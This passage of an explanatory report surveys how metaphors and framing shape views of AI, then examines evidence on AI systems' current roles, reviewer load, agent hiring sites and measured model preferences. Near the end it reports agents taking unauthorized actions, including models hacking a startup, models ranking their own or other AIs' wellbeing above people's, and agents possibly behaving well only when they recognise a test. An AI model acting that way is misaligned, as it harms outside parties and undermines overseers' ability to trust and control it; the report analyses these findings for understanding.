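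Someone who already trusts AI may choose a friendly metaphor for that reason, so Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* is wrong to treat this finding as evidence that people can use metaphors to manipulate trust. Cheng and colleagues warn that their data can't establish what causes what. To find out whether a comparison changes people's minds, researchers have to choose at random who hears it.

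### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions had the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools. In another experiment, the two reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and 71% and 54% favoured enforcement, respectively.

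The word alone had no such effect. When people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, the two groups gave almost identical answers. A metaphor influenced which information about the city people wanted to look up next when it appeared in the opening sentence, but not when it appeared in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that readers use an early metaphor to interpret whatever follows.

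Only 3% of the students in the original experiment said that the metaphor had influenced them. Most pointed to the crime figures, which both groups had seen. If comparisons with AI work the same way, someone who hears the word "pets" at the start of a talk could come away with a different opinion and believe the facts had persuaded them.

### Does the effect survive replication?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that the metaphor still made a difference when people chose from a list of policies instead of suggesting their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) questioned the whole finding in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. They pointed out that phrases elsewhere in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", might support both metaphors. They wrote versions without these phrases and added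 a neutral version that simply called crime a "problem".

Four experiments found no effect from describing crime as a beast rather than a virus. In the largest, which had 1,026 participants, 53% of those who read the beast version ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read the virus version. In the two experiments that also recorded people's opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement, whichever version they read.

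A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They argued that one of the five policies on the list, neighbourhood watch, had changed its meaning. People had rated it 59 in an earlier study but 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Steen's team had counted it as enforcement, as the original experiments did. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the effect reappeared in the largest dataset from Steen's team.

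Changing how to count answers after seeing the results is risky because researchers can choose the method that gives them the result they want. Thibodeau and Boroditsky justified the change with independent ratings, though, and also ran a new experiment without the disputed policy. Its 521 participants could choose only police patrols or education reform, and the metaphor again affected their choices. This is better evidence than the recount, but an effect that depends on how people understand one item in a list is not very robust.

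The effect, if it exists, measured 0.17 and 0.15 in their 2013 experiments, on a scale where statisticians by convention call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. If two groups are equal in size and opinion is evenly divided overall, these values correspond to gaps of 17 and 15 percentage points between the groups, which would be enough to decide many referendums. Analyses that pool many experiments on other subjects suggest that the effect may be smaller. On average, they find that metaphors persuade people slightly better than literal language, but the results vary a lot, and some metaphors make a text less persuasive.

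### Changing the description of AI

Some experiments directly test how descriptions of AI affect people. In an early example, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced a conversational agent to different users with metaphors such as a toddler, a wry teenager or an experienced butler. After using the agent, people rated it more highly when its metaphor had suggested less competence, probably because it then exceeded their expectations. This finding can help designers decide how to introduce a product, but it may not apply to superintelligence, which people can't try before forming an opinion of it.

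A more recent experiment found that anthropomorphic language had very little effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared how 815 people's views of AI changed after they read passages with or without language that attributed human abilities and traits to it. A separate text about the dangers of AI did shift people's views, so the participants were open to persuasion. Hou's team allow that repeated exposure to anthropomorphic language over a longer time might still have an effect.

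This result doesn't show that the comparisons with mothers or conquerors have no effect. Calling AI a conqueror adds human-like language, but it also suggests that AI is dangerous, and the text about danger was the one that affected people. An experiment would have to separate the effects of the language and the danger, for example by giving one group a plain warning that AI might take control and another group the same warning with a comparison to Cortés.

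Surveys can also vary facts about an AI project. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)*, AI researchers and members of the public said how much they would support an imagined project whose AI they believed had subjective experience. Their support depended strongly on the information they received about safeguards. In the basic version, about 42% of the public supported the project and 34% opposed it. Information about safeguards is a good reason to change one's mind about a project, whereas replacing "beast" with "virus" adds no information about crime. Both can change an average score, so the size of the change doesn't show whether people had a good reason for it.

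### AI and God

The small group who compared AI to a god raises the question of whether people treat the two alike. The psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska examined this in *God-like robots* (2020). They asked people to rate their attitudes to AI, robots, divine beings, humans and natural objects, then looked at which ratings were similar. The ratings of AI and robots grouped with those of divine beings, and the ratings of humans grouped with those of natural objects. This is evidence that people's attitudes to AI resemble their attitudes to divine beings, but it doesn't show that they believe AI is divine.

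Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright ran eight experiments with about 2,500 people for *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023). Participants who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider a recommendation from AI instead of a human, on subjects including food, mutual funds and dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them how often humans get things wrong. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for that.

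Neither study tested the effect of telling people that AI is like a god. Someone who hears that comparison might defer to AI or resent it for taking God's place. Luck's argument about God and friendly AI doesn't depend on which reaction is more common, because it concerns whether people should want such a power to exist.

### How a comparison can influence policy

A comparison that influences institutions can affect far more people than those who first hear it. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI. Some are about what AI is, such as a brain or an alien, and others are about how it works, what people use it for or what harm it might do. Another group is about our relationship to it, and includes an animal, a slave, our "mind children" and our evolutionary successor. Each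 draws attention to different duties. Calling AI a slave emphasises human ownership and control, while calling it our child emphasises what parents owe their children.

Maas identifies five stages at which metaphors can influence a technology and the response to it:

1. **Invention.** Thinking of electric cars as computers on wheels may have helped keep engineers and investors interested in the early 2000s.
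2. **Research.** Comparing software code to legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study it.
3. **The political agenda.** Campaigners who emphasised gruesome injuries helped win bans on blinding lasers and landmines. Similar appeals have been less successful against "killer robots".
4. **Policymaking.** Officials who think of AI as a product may turn to product safety law, which can miss risks that arise while developers are still building it.
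5. **Law.** If American courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker may escape liability for false or unlawful statements. If they treat it as a creator of content, its maker may be liable.

Maas's clearest case is the word "cyberspace". For more than a decade, the American military described the internet as another domain of war, alongside land, sea, air and space. Armed forces have commands responsible for such domains, and The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises Maas's view that this language helped justify the creation of US Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the word contributed, because nobody can rerun history with a different metaphor, as psychologists can with a crime report. The military already had computer networks to defend and rivals who were attacking them, so it might have created something similar under another name.

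Maas thinks analogies may be impossible to avoid, and he doesn't recommend that policymakers give them up. He advises them to ask which features a comparison highlights or hides, and what other comparisons they could use instead. A critic gave Matthew Barnett similar advice after Barnett complained about misleading pictures of AI.

### What people expect for themselves

Surveys can also ask people about their future without using a metaphor. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. It asked other respondents, chosen at random, about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced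 AI systems". Their median answer was 10%.

The second version describes only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the first version's. Mentioning a loss of control probably made a particular story easier to imagine. Even experts can therefore give quite different numbers when a question about their own field is reworded.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. It asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share who said fewer was 64% among the public and 39% among the experts.

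Neither question is directly about status. Pew's question concerns the number of jobs, and someone who expects few jobs might imagine either poverty or a comfortable life on dividends. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment, although the two would leave people in very different positions. A respondent who expected everyone to live as well-fed pets might count that as severe disempowerment, or might think the question was about something worse. A survey about status would need separate questions about who will own the machines, whether people will be able to overrule them, and how much weight people's interests will have.

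Even a perfect survey would measure only what people expect, and framing experiments measure how wording changes those expectations. The descriptions of crime in Addison as a beast and as a virus came with the same crime figures, so the difference between the groups is not evidence of which policy would have reduced crime. Similarly, if a speech about mothers and babies made an audience less afraid of superintelligence, that would not be evidence of whether a superintelligence would care about people.

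A popular comparison could still help bring about the future it describes without becoming any more accurate. If most voters came to see AI as humanity's child and rightful heir, fewer might object to handing over power, and succession would become more likely.

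## What present AI systems show about people's roles

Today's AI systems give more direct evidence of people's roles than opinion surveys do, because they already share work with people and make choices that affect them. Most of the evidence on work comes from software companies, including AI developers.

### Supervisors at the laboratories

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale. At the lowest level, AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use without any human involvement.

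In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. People therefore acted as supervisors for about a quarter of the work and directed most of the rest more closely.

But a supervisor may see little of the work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. According to Mint, a second automated system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. That count excludes anything employees noticed while working with their own agents.

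OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI says its agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". People also judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every day a person worked, yet only a minimal share of their output was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The people in this account resemble senior researchers with many interns.

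People may need one another less than they used to. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to AI agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. People can lose a role this way without giving up any formal authority.

The same split between planning and execution appears outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. This division of decisions is close to the partnership J. C. R. Licklider proposed in 1960.

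These companies are measuring themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate its research from records such as Slack messages, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on this subject as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be just a rating error if the raters used the same standard in both months, but the exact level is much less certain.

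### Reviewers who read less

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double their output with AI. The company shared its records, which gave the researchers better access to data than most outsiders have, but it took no part in the analysis. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can check before accepting them.

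| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Reviewers coped mostly by approving changes without comment, and about four in five changes received no written comment from any human reviewer.

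The study by He et al. gives stronger evidence for the decline in human review than for how much AI raised output. Developers chose when to start using AI, and output was rising across the company anyway. The main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46%, well short of the doubling in the raw figures. The study also measures output by counting changes, which doesn't show what those changes achieved.

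Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers later had to undo about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures would miss undiscovered flaws and code that nobody could later understand, but they make it harder to argue that the company needed all the human review it gave up. If human reviewers rarely catch anything that automated ones miss, managers have little reason to keep paying for human review.

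Results from open-source software are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, which is the reverse of the pattern for changes made without AI.

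A reviewer has real authority because a change can't go ahead without approval, but that authority depends on having time to read. That time is now scarce at Anthropic too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck there. Kulveit and colleagues warned that companies would hand over decisions to keep up with competitors. At the company in He's study, people could still refuse a change, but they paid less and less attention when deciding whether to, which didn't require any AI to seek power.

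### Renting a human

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. It is the best-documented service of its kind and now advertises "787k+ profiles" of people for hire. If agents were hiring many of them, people would have a new role doing physical work for AI employers.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. The tasks offered 12,049 places in total, and the site claimed 539,000 registered workers at the time, about 45 for each place. The median pay was $25.

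About a third of the tasks (99) came through software connections that an AI agent could use, and the rest came through the website. This is only a rough indication of how many employers were AI, because a person can also use a software connection and an agent can operate a web browser. The site's own labels were little help, since they described 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software connection.

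There is even less evidence that workers did the jobs and got paid. Posters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of these showed no worker. One of the researchers applied for a small job, following a public Instagram page, and sent proof of having done it, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

By the end of May the site had more tasks, but people still seemed to post most of them. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined advertisements for 779 tasks, all but one from RentAHuman, but did not study payments. Two rival markets were almost empty. The sites labelled the posters of 676 tasks as human and the posters of 72 as agents or bots, and those 72 tasks came from only 20 names. Nearly half of the tasks required some action in the physical world, and for 31% the poster asked workers to prove their identity.

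Reporters who looked at individual jobs found that they were mostly publicity. ITC.ua's *Журналіст два дні працював на ШІ з платформи RentAHuman* summarises how the Wired journalist Reece Rogers tried to work there for two days. No agent contacted him, even after he cut his rate from $20 an hour to $5. An agent offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic as thanks for creating Claude, but the note turned out to advertise an AI startup. Rogers earned nothing, but the outlet also links to a story about an American who made $100 through the site, so some people may well have been paid.

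In another case, an agent supposedly hired a man to return a captured lobster to the sea. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni* reports that human operators supervised throughout, although they said the AI had made most of the decisions, including choosing the man from dozens of applicants. The system recorded a payment, but the man said he had received nothing for two days' work.

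AI agents can advertise for human help on RentAHuman and may sometimes choose who gets the job, but this is poor evidence that they have become employers. An agent generally spends its operator's money on its operator's behalf. In that case, the worker is assisting the operator through an AI, and the operator probably owes the wages.

### What is a life worth to GPT-4o?

How people and AI divide their work reveals little about how much weight AI would give people's interests. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, tried to measure this by making language models choose between outcomes. The method works roughly like this:

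1. A model reads two descriptions, such as some number of people in Japan being saved from a terminal illness and some number in the United States, and has to choose the one it prefers. The researchers repeat the question with the order reversed.
2. They give each outcome a score, called a utility, so that the scores predict the choices as well as possible.
3. They vary the number of people, N, and fit a curve for each group: utility = a × ln N + b. Here ln is the natural logarithm, a measures how much extra people matter to the model, and b is the group's starting score.
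4. They find the numbers at which two groups have the same utility. The ratio between those numbers is the exchange rate.

By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models made more consistent choices, which Mazeika's team took as evidence that values emerge as models grow.

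The exchange rate sounds more alarming than it should because a large rate can come from small differences in scores. If two groups have the same a and their starting scores differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where e is about 2.718. With invented numbers, a d of 2.3 and an a of 1 give a rate of about 10, and so do a d of 0.23 and an a of 0.1. In the second case the model hardly distinguishes between the nationalities, or between one life and ten. Indifference to the number of lives would be a serious fault in anyone who had to allocate medicine, but it is a different fault from contempt for Americans.

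The choices may also be unstable. A model that has to pick one of two options can't answer that the lives are equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested surveys of models' cultural values and found that minor changes in method could greatly change the results. An exchange rate from one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of a settled value, though a consistent bias across many wordings would be stronger evidence.

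In a later study, *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues found that models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did, but were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. When a human and an animal were described as having equal mental capacities, however, the models showed no preference between the species, and they tended to save the animal when it was more capable. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models' choices depend on mental capacity rather than species as such. A model that applied this rule to itself would have a reason to put advanced AI before people, whether or not that ranking is morally right.

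These tests record only models' stated preferences. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), by Shen, Clark and Mitra, compared models' stated values with the actions they selected in particular situations, and found that the two often did not match. Selecting an action from a description is also only answering a question, and GPT-4o has never actually had to choose between saving ten people in one hospital and one person in another.

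### Choosing between people

AI systems already help to decide who gets a job or which product someone buys, and bias in these decisions could harm people even if the systems have no preferences about people's lives. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues including Jan Kulveit gave language models pairs of descriptions of things such as products and scientific papers, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than not, and they generally preferred it more strongly than human judges did. If firms used such models to screen applications, people who wrote their own would be at a disadvantage.

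*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had models play an employer. Candidates came from four invented ethnic groups, and all were equally likely to succeed in any job. The player assigned each candidate to a job and then learned whether the candidate had succeeded. People playing this game tend to draw conclusions about a group from bad luck. For example, if a member of one group, the Tufas, fails as a doctor, they stop hiring Tufas as doctors. Models were more likely than people to form such biases. The candidates were fictional, but an AI could reject a real applicant for the same bad reason, even if it neither disliked her nor wanted anything she had.

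Negotiation bears more directly on how a stronger party treats a weaker one. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents bargain with each other as buyers and sellers. The more capable agents got better deals for the people they represented, at the expense of those with weaker agents. Negotiators are supposed to do this, so it isn't evidence of cruelty, but it suggests that Katja Grace's ants would need a skilled negotiator, as well as a way to communicate, to get good terms from humans.

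None of these experiments gives an AI lasting control over a weaker being whose interests conflict with its own, the situation that the gorilla and pet comparisons describe. A closer test might give an agent a long project and a simulated creature that kept getting in its way, with no instructions about the creature. Researchers could see whether the agent moved it, worked around it or deleted it. Even then, the agent might behave well because it recognised the test.

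### Agents that exceed their authority

AI agents took unauthorized actions affecting outside parties in several incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

Such incidents show that present agents will sometimes ignore other people's property rights while pursuing a task, but not what the agents thought of the people affected. The same damage could come from an agent that never considered the victims, one that considered them and decided they didn't matter, or one that mistook a real company for part of an exercise. The ant comparison fits at least the first. The incidents are also good evidence that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile.

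People could still respond in ways no gorilla can. After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI shut down the service it used to train its models, restored it with more restrictions, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it tightened restrictions on a model called Astra. The next week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Although people had full authority over Astra, the total amount of training in that category hardly changed.

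Developers currently train AI to be helpful to people, watch what it does, and keep the power to switch it off. Its behaviour under these conditions can't show how it would behave without them. The same is true of a prisoner's good conduct, or an employee's while the manager is in the room. Developers could also change the training. *Utility Engineering* describes retraining a model to make choices closer to those of a simulated assembly of citizens, and reports that its political bias fell. Similar methods could make a model care more about people, or only about the people who own it.
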